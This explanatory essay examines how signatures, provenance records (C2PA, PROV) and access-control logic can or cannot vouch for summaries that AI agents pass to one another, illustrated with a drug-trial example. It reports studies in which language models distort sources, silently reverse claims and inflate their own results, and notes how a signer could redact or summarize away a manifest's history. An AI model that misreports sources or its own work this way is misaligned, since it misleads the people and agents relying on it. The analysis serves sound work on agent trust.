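# Who vouches for a summary: signatures, source links, attested pipelines and reviewer sign-off between AI agents

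## Why a signature does not survive rewriting

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, carries out a task over many steps. It plans, searches, calls other software, keeps notes and exchanges messages with other agents. An agent therefore reads some text that other agents wrote, and it often has to decide on its own whether to rely on that text.

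If a publisher signs a text and it is passed on unchanged, any later reader can check the signature. But agents seldom pass text on unchanged. They summarize, merge and rewrite it, which produces derived content, a new text whose bytes match none of its sources, so the sources' signatures do not cover it. The agent can sign the new text itself, which shows who issued it but not whether it says what the sources say. Builders of agent systems have three main ways to give the next reader more evidence: links from each claim to the source passage behind it, proof of how a program produced the text, and sign-off by a reviewer.

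### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Even a tiny change to the input gives a very different hash. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added to the end of the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25.

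A digital signature builds on this. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message *m*, the signer's software computes the hash H(*m*) and combines it with the private key to produce the signature *s*. A reader who receives some text *m′* with *s* computes H(*m′*) and uses the public key to check it against *s*. The check succeeds only when H(*m′*) equals H(*m*), which in practice means the two texts are the same, byte for byte. Nobody without the private key could have produced *s*.

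A provenance record adds the content's history, listing its sources, the steps taken and the people or programs involved. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes an open standard for labelling media, defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. The signer can put the record and the content's hash under one signature, so that a change to either can be detected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes an agent's trace from its provenance. The trace is the raw log of a run, made up of documents, tool calls, messages and answers. Provenance adds the relations among them, such as which passage a claim derives from and which search found that passage. A text's lineage is the stated account of which sources, steps and agents it came from.

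These tools are enough for a text that nobody alters. If the reader has a reliable copy of the publisher's public key, a valid signature shows that the words are the publisher's, complete and in order, even if careless or hostile intermediaries passed the text along. Because an exact copy is identical to its source, the signature also establishes fidelity, which means that a derived text says what its sources say, with nothing added, changed or misleadingly left out.

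### A notice, a summary and a brief

Suppose publisher P signs this notice: in a trial of 400 patients, drug X cut relapses from 20% to 15% in adults under 65 and made no difference in older patients.

Suppose an agent changes one word of the notice and passes it on with P's signature. The check fails whether the agent replaces "cut" with "reduced", which keeps the meaning, or "under" with "over", which reverses it. A hash depends on the exact bytes of the text and not on their meaning, so a failed check shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. Deleting words also makes the check fail, because even an exact copy of P's sentence up to the words "under 65" is a different string of bytes from the one P signed.

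So no summary can carry its source's signature, however good the summary is. The agent can attach the original notice with P's signature, which proves what P wrote, but the recipient still has to read both texts and compare them.

Agent A writes in its summary of the notice that drug X "cuts relapses by a quarter", and signs the summary. That is correct for adults under 65, since 5 points out of 20 is a quarter. But the summary doesn't mention age, and the reduction for the whole trial must have been smaller, assuming that some of the older patients relapsed. Agent B then uses A's summary to write a brief that recommends drug X for all patients, and signs the brief. Agent C receives the brief and has to decide whether to rely on it.

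C checks the signatures on the notice, the summary and the brief, and all are valid. Nobody has forged a document or tampered with one in transit. But the summary left out the age limit, the one fact from which a doctor would know not to expect a benefit in a patient of 80.

### Issuer, inputs, fidelity, truth

C might want to know who issued the brief, what went into it, whether it is faithful to its sources, and whether it is true. A signature identifies the issuer. A provenance record lists the inputs, provided that whoever wrote the record was honest and complete. Neither shows whether the brief is faithful to its sources or true.

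Even a good record of inputs does not establish that a summary is faithful, because an input can influence an output without supporting it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without justifying it. Similarly, a record that P's notice went into A's summary is accurate, but the notice does not support a statement about relapses in general. The survey calls derivation without support "attributable hallucination" and treats it as a failure that can be measured separately.

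Even if P's notice reports the trial accurately, it can be wrong about the drug, and a faithful summary would repeat the error. Suppose the trial gave half its patients drug X and the other half a placebo, and suppose, generously, that nearly all of them were under 65. Then about 40 of 200 relapsed without the drug and about 30 of 200 with it. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least that wide, in either direction, would still occur nearly one time in five. C2PA likewise says that its own records cannot on their own show that content is accurate or factual.

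Conversely, a text can be unfaithful to its source and still be true. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim in line with what models have learned and the other claimed the opposite. Models were asked only to summarize them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported about 99% of the documents that fit what models have learned and 66.7% of those that contradicted it. The study counts open refusals as failures, although they mislead nobody. On safety-related material, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of the safety-related cases after a training stage that tunes a model to preferred answers. A reader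 who wants facts about the world might welcome some of those reversals, but a reader who needs to know what the source said would get the opposite, even with a valid signature on the summary.

### How much one rewrite distorts

This would matter little if agents rewrote carefully. In the best-known measurement, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: a finding about a measured group becomes a statement about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), a past-tense result moves into the present tense, and a description becomes a recommendation. In the drug X case, A's "cuts relapses" makes the first two changes and B's brief makes the third.

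In one real example, an abstract concluded that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, improved blood-sugar control more than placebo did through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body-mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and added the word "safe" to the conclusion.

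Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told the model not to introduce inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across all models, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries written by human experts for a medical digest did not differ significantly from the original articles, and neither did those by the Claude models in the study. The measure is strict enough to count changing "shedding was frequent" to "shedding is common" as a broadening, though that change would harm few readers. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date.

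In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether summaries of clinical notes keep the difference between "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia". They used rules to mark 9,184 such expressions in 1,200 documents, then had three models from 2025 either summarize the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. With a plain prompt, the models dropped roughly half of the findings or more. Of the findings that survived, between 34% and 46% kept their original degree of certainty, about two in five became definite statements, and around 2% or less became more doubtful. Reviewers who checked a sample of the marked expressions found 82% of them correct, so the exact rates deserve some caution. But labelling errors cannot easily explain why results on the same documents improved by 7 to 19 points when the prompt asked the models to preserve hedges, though the best result was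 still only 62.5%.

*Faithful by Design* (2026), a smaller evaluation, covers the task that agent A performed. One annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries from three language models on a scale from 1 to 3. The summaries scored worst on statements with no basis in the trial record (mean 1.55), followed by numerical accuracy (2.29). One annotator's scores are weak evidence of how often these errors occur, but the types of error match those found in the larger studies.

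The closest measurement for models of late 2026 comes from a related task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked OpenAI and Anthropic systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a given research question, then checked how their answers described the papers they cited. On 40 questions from newly accepted papers, the answers contained 43 statements that a cited paper had answered the question or all but one element of it, and 34 of those statements were wrong. Each statement describes what a source establishes, as a summary does, though the answers are not strictly summaries. Models' accounts of their own work show a similar slant. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a piece for the research group Epoch AI, found that write-ups by two models inflated their results and novelty, mostly by omission.

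*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) suggests that C should not simply discount what it reads, because rewriting can weaken claims as well as overstate them. In its examples, GPT-6 Astra weakened paragraphs from research papers when it rewrote them. It dropped a figure of 30–50%, and it replaced a claim that a model was general with a statement that the results do not establish general applicability. The rest of the original paper justified one of these retractions. Such caution may improve a text, but it is still a change that the original authors did not make. A summary of P's notice in this style might keep the age limit and lose the 20% and the 15%.

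Greater capability alone may not solve the problem either. Zahraei and colleagues found that the difference in fidelity between agreeable and disagreeable documents was 7 points in the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 26 in the larger. Zyskind compared 22 models on the same papers and found that the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was open, but were further from saying so plainly in an ordinary answer. The two studies measure different things, and neither gives an error rate for summaries in general.

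The receiving agent also has weaknesses. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated scientific conclusions, including unquantified ones such as "drug X cuts relapses", more highly than laypeople or experts did. The paper concedes that models know more of the literature and that their higher ratings may sometimes be justified. But an agent in C's place, reading a flat statement with no group or number, is probably less inclined than a doctor to ask which patients it covers.

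The systems that produce this distortion can also detect much of it. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers as a separate task, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 31 of their 34 wrong statements. In a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong statements and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. Du and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, where one of their models could name the right degree of certainty 78% of the time when that was its only task. But such a check needs the source, and the brief C has does not contain P's notice.

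## What a signature on a summary says

C can verify that P signed the notice, A signed the summary and B signed the brief. In the early 1990s a group of computer scientists, most of them at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out what a reader may conclude from such facts. They developed their logic for computer networks, where a machine acting for a user might ask a file server to delete a file. But the logic covers any statement that one party makes or relays, so it also applies to summaries.

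### The logic of "says"

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) calls anything that can make a statement a principal, including people, machines, groups and cryptographic keys. The formula "A says *s*" means that principal A makes the statement *s*, which may be a command or a statement of fact. A companion paper, *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992), explains that, strictly, the formula means the reader can proceed as though A had uttered *s*, even if A never did.

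One principal "speaks for" another if, whenever the first says something, the reader may treat the second as saying it too. P's key speaks for P, so a valid signature lets C infer "P says *s*" from "P's key says *s*". To infer *s* itself, C also needs the premise "P controls *s*", which is short for "if P says *s*, then *s*" and expresses C's trust in P on that subject. C might trust P about P's own trials but not about a competitor's drugs.

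The calculus treats relayed statements as quotation. "A quoting P says *t*" means that A says that P says *t*. P may not have said *t*, because A "could be mistaken or lying", as Lampson and colleagues put it. A stronger form, "A for P", requires proof that P delegated authority to A.

P can hand over authority by signing the statement "A speaks for P". The 1992 paper has an axiom that lets a reader accept this statement from P, on the reasoning that A could have asked P to make each statement directly, so P gives away nothing that it could not do itself. A footnote adds that the axiom is too powerful in its general form, for instance when the principal is a group. Abadi and colleagues leave it out of their general axioms because it would let any member of a group admit new members. P can also hand over less authority by letting A speak for it only on certain statements, such as those about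 one file. Howell and Kotz, in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extended the calculus to such restricted grants and found that these grants have some surprising consequences.

### Drug X in the calculus

Let *s* be P's notice and *t* the statement that drug X cuts relapses by a quarter. Suppose A presents *t* as P's finding. C then has two facts:

- P says *s*.
- A says that P says *t*.

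C wants to conclude that P says *t*, but this does not follow from these two facts alone. C could justify this conclusion in three ways.

C could try to derive *t* from the notice without relying on A. In the calculus, a principal says everything that follows logically from what it says, so if *t* followed from *s*, C could conclude that P says *t*. "Among the trial's patients under 65, relapses fell by a quarter" follows with a little arithmetic, but "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" doesn't, because the notice limits the benefit to one age group.

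This test is strict about anything a summary adds but poor at catching what it leaves out. "Drug X made no difference in older patients" follows from the notice, but would badly mislead as a summary of the whole notice. Under the rules, P also says every logical truth, including that it is either raining or not raining. Ordinary indirect quotation is narrower. Philosophers of language have pointed out that a true report of what someone said can give only part of it, but that a claim doesn't count as something they said merely because it follows from their words.

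P could instead authorize A by signing "A speaks for P on summaries of this notice". Then whenever A says *t*, C could treat P as saying *t*. (If A says that *P* says *t*, C can conclude only that "P says that P says *t*". Abadi and colleagues decided against a general rule that would reduce this to "P says *t*", so C would have to assume it for P.) P's signature on the notice doesn't grant A this authority, and P has good reason not to grant it, because every mistake in A's summaries would become P's own statement.

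The remaining option is for C to trust A's reports of what P says, without P's involvement. In the calculus, C adopts the premise "A controls (P says *t*)". This resembles the simplest delegation scheme in the 1993 paper, in which a workstation sends a request in a user's name without a certificate from the user. The server then checks whether its own list of trusted principals includes that workstation quoting that user. Abadi and colleagues consider this scheme hardly satisfactory in general and prefer a certificate. For summaries, though, such an arrangement is probably normal, since few publishers appoint their summarizers. C's conclusion is then only as good as its reasons for thinking that A reports accurately.

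If B's brief properly cites A, C has "B says that A says that P says *t*" and must trust B about A as well as A about P. If the brief only recommends the drug, C has no stated connection to P.

### Two worlds with the same signature

Even if C could establish that P says *t*, *t* could still be false. Alpay and Alpay (2026) prove in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that no signature can settle whether a signed statement is true. They compare two worlds with the same keys, the same signed bytes and the same inputs to the program that checks them. In one world the statement is true, and in the other the signer has made an honest mistake. Because its inputs are the same, the program behaves the same way in both worlds and cannot be certain to be right in both. For drug X, the trial result reflects a real effect in one world and chance in the other, and P signs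 the same notice in each.

The proof shows that a signature alone cannot give C certainty. It can still contribute evidence by tying a statement to a signer whose past statements C can look up.

The same argument applies to fidelity while C has only A's summary. P's notice might have reported a benefit at every age, and A's summary could still have been identical. Once C obtains the notice, C can tell these cases apart by reading it. No single document can settle whether the summary is true, because even a second trial could be wrong.

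Alpay and Alpay also cover quotations inside signed records. In their design, an archivist signs a record with separate fields for who vouches for it, whom it quotes, what kind of statement it is and which earlier records it came from. The signature covers all of these fields, but it does not show that the quoted speaker wrote or signed the quoted words. If A names P as the speaker, A's signature proves only that A named P.

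### Reporting and asserting

A's signature establishes that A made a statement, but it is less clear what A has committed to by making it. In *Forms of Talk*, Goffman (1981) divided the everyday idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed to them. Computer security uses "principal" more broadly. One person usually fills all three roles, but an interpreter translating a politician's speech is only the animator of its opinions, and a speechwriter may be their author.

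In an ordinary quotation, the roles are fairly easy to separate. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman, Ann, repeats something her husband, Don, said. Ann is the animator, and Don is held accountable in the conversation as the author. The roles are harder to separate in a summary. A chose the words "cuts relapses by a quarter", so A is their author even if the sentence begins "P reports that". A reader who treats P as the principal holds P to wording that P never saw.

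One view is that A asserts what it writes, and so answers for its truth. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) surveys two versions of the idea that to assert something is to commit oneself to it. Charles Peirce's model was the affidavit, where a person goes before a notary and accepts penalties if the statement is false. In everyday talk the penalty is a loss of reputation. On Robert Brandom's account, a person who asserts something takes on a duty to respond to a proper challenge by giving grounds, defeating the challenge or retracting. The speaker also gives others permission to repeat the statement and refer any challenger back to the speaker.

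Suppose C objects that the notice reports no benefit in older patients. B can refer C to A, since A asserted that the drug cuts relapses by a quarter. A can't refer C to P, because P didn't assert that. A must find other evidence or retract the claim. On Brandom's account, A's commitment lasts until A retracts it. But A's signature on the old summary will still verify after the retraction, so A also needs a way to tell readers that it has withdrawn the summary.

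The opposing view is that A, as a summarizer, asserts only "P says *t*", so A is responsible for reporting P accurately and not for whether the claim about the drug is true. A good argument for this view is that a critic can summarize a paper in order to attack it, and nobody takes the critic to be asserting the paper's conclusions. If summarizing a claim meant asserting it, nobody could faithfully summarize a mistaken source without making a false assertion.

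A's actual summary fails on either view, since P did not say *t*. The two views differ when the summary is accurate and P is wrong. Suppose A had kept the age limit and the trial result turned out to be due to chance. On the first view, A has itself made a claim about the drug. Until the error came to light, A could answer a challenge by referring it to P, who did assert the finding. Now A must find other grounds, such as another trial, or retract. On the second view, A did its job, which was to read the notice carefully, attribute the finding to P and keep P's limits on it. A would also have to answer for its selection, because a series of accurate reports can mislead if A picks only the favourable findings.

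Defamation law has had to choose between these views, since people who repeat a damaging falsehood often argue that they only reported it. According to *Republication in the Internet age*, an article from the American press-freedom group RCFP, most jurisdictions treat someone who repeats a defamatory falsehood as its publisher, with the same liability as the original speaker. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information website, says the same rule applies there, so merely quoting someone's words counts as publishing them, and each repetition counts as a new publication.

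The exceptions come closer to the reporting view. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Republication By Spreading Rumors or Reporting What Others Have Said*, a law firm's article, explains that liability for passing on a rumour depends largely on how far the person adopts the statement as their own. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, describes a limited privilege for people who pass on a rumour privately and call it a rumour. It also reports that several high courts, including New York's, have rejected a general privilege for neutral reporting of other people's accusations. Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a newspaper could be liable for printing a politician's statements if it knew they were probably false. American law gives almost complete immunity to people who republish others' content online, though a summary in A's own words may not count as someone else's content.

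These rules protect reputations, and nobody could sue A for defamation over drug X. But the Pennsylvania case suggests a sensible middle position for summaries, in which a reporter who clearly attributes a statement doesn't have to prove it, and is still responsible for repeating it if they have reason to think it's false.

A signature doesn't show whether A is asserting a claim or reporting what P says. "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" reads as an assertion, while "P's notice reports that relapses fell by a quarter in patients under 65" reads as a report. A could state its role in the text it signs, and C2PA's standard draws a related line between what a signer answers for and what it does not. An operator could also restrict the role in advance, for example by letting A sign reports of what P says while keeping for itself the right to sign conclusions about the drug. *AuthorityLens*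 (2026), which applies the idea of principals to agents built on language models, describes a similar difference between two banking systems. In one, a case handler can pay out money directly, and in the other it can only request a payment for a reviewer to approve.

### Whether an agent can answer for anything

Both views assume that A can answer for what it writes. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) doubt this in *AI assertion*. They argue that only something subject to sanctions from others can make assertions, and that language models don't meet this condition even when developers have trained them to give correct answers. People can, however, use AI systems to produce assertions on their own behalf. On that account, whoever operates A is the principal, in Goffman's sense, behind its summary.

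Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that treating chatbots as proxies for people leaves nobody to answer for some of what the chatbots say. That seems plausible for agent A, whose operator may never have read the notice or the summary, or even know that either exists. Löhr concludes that we must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them.

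The philosophical question matters less to C than whether anyone loses anything when A is wrong. An operator that registers A's key under its own name and could lose customers over A's errors has a reason to care about them. If A can discard its key and start again with a new one, it has no reputation to lose, and its signature gives C little of the assurance that Peirce saw in an affidavit.

### Semantic laundering

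The software around an agent can hide all of this from C. Agents call tools, which are programs that provide information or carry out actions, and some tools are themselves language models. If B calls A as a tool, A's sentence about drug X may arrive in B's working record marked as a tool result, in the same format as a laboratory reading.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) calls this kind of promotion semantic laundering. It defines the support for a statement as a chain that links it to observations by accepted rules of inference. Laundering occurs when a weakly supported statement passes through a boundary, such as a tool call, and is then treated as strongly supported, although no step added an observation or a validated rule. In one example, a model acting as a medical expert answers "Pneumonia, prescribe amoxicillin", a hypothesis with a confidence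 of 0.65. The system stores this answer as an observation and can then state the diagnosis without qualification.

Their main theorem holds that under three assumptions a system can't avoid circular justification:

1. The system treats the outputs of agents and of tools as statements of one interchangeable type.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
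3. It assigns each statement a status (assert, assert conditionally or refuse), and statements from language models may influence that status.

In the proof, an agent's model produces a statement, and a tool passes it to a second model, which returns a verdict. By the second assumption, the verdict counts as an observation, and by the third, it helps set the status of the first statement. One piece of model output has certified another without any new information from the world. Romanchuk and Bondar call this self-licensing. They infer that a stronger second model would not fix the problem, and that using one language model to judge another is structurally unsound when the system does not distinguish their outputs from observations.

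Their remedy is to label tools by what they do. An observer, such as a sensor or a database query, reads the state of the world. A computation, such as sorting, transforms observations in a fixed way. A generator, such as a language model, produces new statements, which the system must never record as observations. In their sample code, a confirmed result from an observer counts as strong, while anything from a generator always counts as weak.

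The diagnosis is useful, and B's software would do better to record A's sentence as something A said. But the theorem is narrower than it may sound. It depends almost entirely on the second assumption, and Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the trouble arises only when a system accepts model output as observation. They say that most current agent frameworks do this, but they support the claim with model code of their own rather than a survey of real systems.

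"Circular" is also too strong a word for what the proof shows. Asking one witness about another's story isn't circular just because both answer in sentences. The value of the check depends on whether the second witness has separate information. A second model that sees only A's summary has very little, but one that reads P's notice adds something that A's sentence lacked. By the paper's own definition, a new observation strengthens support, yet the sample code would still treat that model's verdict as weak.

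That rule discards useful evidence. When Zyskind had models check statements against the cited papers, a correct statement was about seven times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If C had thought a statement equally likely to be right or wrong, a pass would raise its chance of being right to about 88%. Reviewers will not always do this well, and a model may share the blind spots of the model it checks.

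The labels have a loophole as well. Suppose A saves its summary in a shared database and B retrieves it with a query. The query counts as an observer, so A's sentence could come back labelled as an observation. The logic of "says" handles this better, because the query shows that the database contains a text in which A says *t*, and B still has to decide whether to trust A. A label therefore has to stay with the statement as it moves, and someone has to have applied it correctly. Alpay and Alpay distinguish six kinds of statement in their records, including observations, quotations, interpretations and generated text. They list correct labelling among their assumptions because no signature can guarantee it.

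### Can a summary give good grounds for belief?

Romanchuk and Bondar hold that the quality of the component that produced a statement doesn't affect how well supported the statement is. Philosophers who study testimony, or what people learn from the word of others, have good reasons to disagree. Jennifer Lackey gives the example of a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils come to know something she doesn't know herself, because she doesn't believe it. Lackey holds that whether listeners gain knowledge depends on whether the speaker's statements are reliable, not on whether the speaker has that knowledge.

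If that is right, A's summary can give C good grounds for belief even if A doesn't understand or believe anything about drug X. A might even create grounds that no source contained, for example by merging three trial reports and correctly drawing a conclusion that none of them states. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) allows for something similar. It denies that language models transmit knowledge the way assertion does, but accepts that they may transmit it in another way.

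*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a language model inherits what people have testified to but lacks the standing of a witness, and that what it inherits supports belief only if the means of correcting errors survive training. It predicts that models will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than sources, exact wording and defeaters (facts that would cancel a statement's support). P's age limit, for example, is a defeater for the claim that drug X cuts relapses in general. The prediction is about what models retain from training, but studies of single rewrites show similar losses, such as dropped doses and hedges.

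C can find out how reliable A's summaries are, but not from one signed summary. Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reason to trust what the speaker says. Philosophers disagree about whether people need such a reason to believe one another, but models overstate their sources so often that C would be unwise to trust a summary without one. If A signs all its summaries with the same key, C can check a sample against the sources and count how many were faithful. The count is a guide to the next summary only if the operator has not since replaced the model behind the key.

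## How provenance standards record a text made from other texts

To check a sample of A's summaries against their sources, C has to know which sources A used. Three formats could record this. C2PA's Content Credentials were designed for media files, PROV is a general vocabulary for describing the history of things, and nanopublications are a format for single scientific statements.

### How a C2PA record fits together

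Suppose A saves its summary as a text file and attaches a C2PA record. Under version 2.3 of the C2PA technical specification (C2PA, 2026), the record contains C2PA assertions, each a data structure that holds one statement about the file, such as which program made it or which edits someone applied. A's software then writes a C2PA claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

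One of the C2PA assertions, the hard binding, contains a hash of the text. C's software can check the signature on the C2PA claim, then recompute the hash of each C2PA assertion and compare it with the one in the C2PA claim. Finally, it recomputes the hash of the text and compares it with the one in the hard binding. If the signature is valid and all the hashes match, the manifest belongs to this text and neither has changed since A signed.

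Version 2.3 added a way to embed a manifest in plain text, as a run of invisible Unicode characters. Software that checks the text removes those characters, puts the rest into a standard form and hashes it. The manifest can also be stored in a separate file.

The signer is normally the software or hardware that made the record, and C2PA's default list of trusted certificates is for such products. An extension lets named people add their own statements. Validation checks that the record is well formed, untampered and tied to the file. C still has to decide whether to believe the record, based partly on who signed it.

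### Which statements the signer answers for

Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, C2PA has divided the assertions in a claim into two lists. The signer is responsible for the "created" assertions, while the "gathered" ones come from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a person typing into a form. The signature covers both lists, but C2PA does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers who use its C2PA software, describes a gathered assertion as "This was already present; I preserved it." Version 2.4 keeps the division, and C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* for that version requires a created list and allows a gathered one.

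C2PA illustrates the difference with a photograph's location data. The hard binding may cover that data, so nobody can change it unnoticed, but the signer is not responsible for its accuracy. If the signer copies the location into a created C2PA assertion, it presents the location as its own statement.

This split resembles the difference between asserting and reporting, but it applies to statements about the file, not statements in it. "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" is part of A's text. The hard binding shows that A signed a record for those words, but the sentence is in neither list, so C can't tell from the split whether A is asserting it or reporting what P says.

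It is possible that nobody vouches even for the statement that A used P's notice. By default, the Content Authenticity Initiative's software puts only the hard binding in the created list and everything else in the gathered list. According to the guide, developers should mark as created any statement they want to attribute to the signer, such as which files went into the work. If A's operator never changes the default, A's signature covers the entry that names P's notice, but under C2PA's rules A does not answer for that entry because it is in the gathered list. C should check which list the entry is in before assuming that A vouches for it.

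### Ingredients and their relations

C2PA calls an existing file that someone uses to make a new one an ingredient. A separate C2PA assertion describes each ingredient and gives its relation to the new file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing ingredients* lists three:

- parentOf: the new file is an edited or converted version of the ingredient. A manifest can have only one parent, and its first recorded action must be opening that parent.
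- componentOf: the ingredient is one of the parts that make up the new file. The manifest must also record the action of placing it there.
- inputTo: the ingredient was an input to a computation, such as a run of an AI model, that led to the new file.

A's summary fits inputTo best, since a model read the notice and wrote a new text. If A merged three trial reports, it could list all three as inputs but only one as a parent. If A pasted P's results table into the summary, the table would be a component. A chooses the label, and the boundaries between labels are loose, so an agent that shortened the notice sentence by sentence could reasonably call the notice the parent.

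C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper on labelling AI output, recommends inputTo for everything that went into a generation, including the prompt, reference images and settings such as the random seed. It describes such inputs as "contextual provenance rather than compositional derivation". That description is fair, because C can learn from the entry that the notice was available to A's model, but not whether any sentence in the summary depends on it.

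A also has to label how the summary was made, and the standard's labels fit text poorly. The white paper's label for pure AI output applies to files made without pre-existing media as primary inputs, which on a strict reading excludes every summary. The Content Authenticity Initiative describes the same label more broadly, as media made with a model derived from sampled content. On either reading, C can learn from the label that an AI model was involved, but not how closely the summary followed its source.

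If P's notice has its own manifest, A's software should include it alongside A's manifest. B's software should then include both with the brief, so that C receives a provenance record reaching back to P. If the notice has no manifest, the record stops at A's description of it. Under version 2.3, checking software normally reports an ingredient without a manifest as having unknown provenance, but reports nothing if the ingredient is marked inputTo. The C2PA white paper, which cites version 2.4, describes the report as covering these inputs too. Depending on its software, C may get no warning that A's source is undocumented.

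### What a later reader cannot recheck

The tree usually contains the ingredients' records but not the ingredients. C2PA explains in its introduction to version 2.4 that a later reader then can't verify an ingredient's hard binding, because there is nothing to hash. Later readers instead rely on the software that added the ingredient, which checked the binding at the time and recorded the result.

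For drug X, C can still verify P's signature on P's manifest, which contains the hash of the notice. But C can't confirm that A worked from the text with that hash. A's software might have read an altered copy and wrongly recorded a match, and nothing in the tree would reveal it.

Version 2.3 offers two ways to check an ingredient. The fuller one repeats every check except the comparison with the content. The quicker one, for software that relies on the earlier signer's results, only compares the ingredient's manifest with the hash the signer recorded for it. The Content Authenticity Initiative says its software checks an ingredient's certificates when someone adds the ingredient, not when a reader validates the finished file. It also warns that a file with valid credentials can have ingredients with invalid ones. A valid result for B's brief therefore doesn't mean that A's summary passed,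 so C has to check the ingredient results separately.

This gap is a bigger problem for video than for text, because texts are small. An ingredient record has a field that can hold the ingredient itself or point to it, and the C2PA white paper uses this field to embed prompts. A could embed P's entire notice there. C could then read the notice, hash it, and compare the result with P's hard binding. Or C could fetch the notice from P's website and check it the same way. Either way, C would know that it has the notice A named, but not whether A's model read it or whether A also used a press release without recording it.

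The record can also miss a step altogether. In an example from C2PA, one person crops a picture with a tool that doesn't support the standard, and another then edits and signs it with a tool that does. C2PA says the new signer "implicitly attests" to the crop. By the same reasoning, if someone uses an ordinary text editor to cut P's notice off after the words "under 65", and A then edits and signs the shortened notice, A vouches for the cut.

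That is hard to accept if A does not know that anyone cut the text. It also seems inconsistent with the gathered list, where a signer is not responsible even for statements it included itself. If P's manifest was still attached after the cut, A's software would find that the text no longer matched it and could record the failure. If the manifest was lost with the rest of the notice, A and C would both see a short text with no known history.

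### Removing and summarizing the history

When a file becomes an ingredient, C2PA also lets the new signer redact assertions from the ingredient's manifest. The original signature stays valid because it covers the C2PA claim, which contains only the hashes of the assertions. The new signer must list the label of each removed assertion, so a reader can see what type of information is missing but not what it was.

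C2PA allows redaction for good reasons. In one of its examples, a human rights group removes information about the person who filmed police violence. But nobody may redact the most important parts, which are the hard binding and the record of actions, and a signer can't redact its own manifest.

But ingredient records have no such protection. B could redact the entry in A's manifest that names P's notice, and if nothing else refers to P's manifest, the rules require B's software to remove that manifest too. The brief could still pass validation, but C would see that B had removed an ingredient record from A's manifest and would have to ask B or A what it was.

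B could also replace part of the history with its own description. The C2PA white paper describes ingredient records that have no manifest, in which the signer states the type of source directly. One use it lists is "pruning, optimizing or summarizing a branch" of the history. B could drop the manifests of A and P and write one entry in their place, such as "AI-generated summary of a trial notice", which would make that part of the history derived content too.

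*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a short summary of a technical study of C2PA, concludes that nobody should yet rely on the standard for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. But fixing the standard's security flaws would not remove the limits described here, because redaction and branch summaries are deliberate features.

### PROV

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the PROV standard in 2013. PROV describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a text or a dataset. An activity happens over time and uses or generates entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for what happened. A PROV record could include an activity called "summarizing" that used P's notice and generated the summary, with A as the responsible agent.

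PROV records derivation as a separate statement, because an activity can use one thing and generate another that doesn't derive from it. For example, A's model might read both P's notice and a house style guide. PROV lets A state that the model used both and that the summary derives only from the notice. C2PA would record both just as inputs.

PROV also has three special kinds of derivation:

- Quotation: someone repeats all or part of a text.
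- Revision: the new text is a revised version of the old one and keeps much of its content.
- Primary source: the new text relies on a source whose maker had direct experience of the subject.

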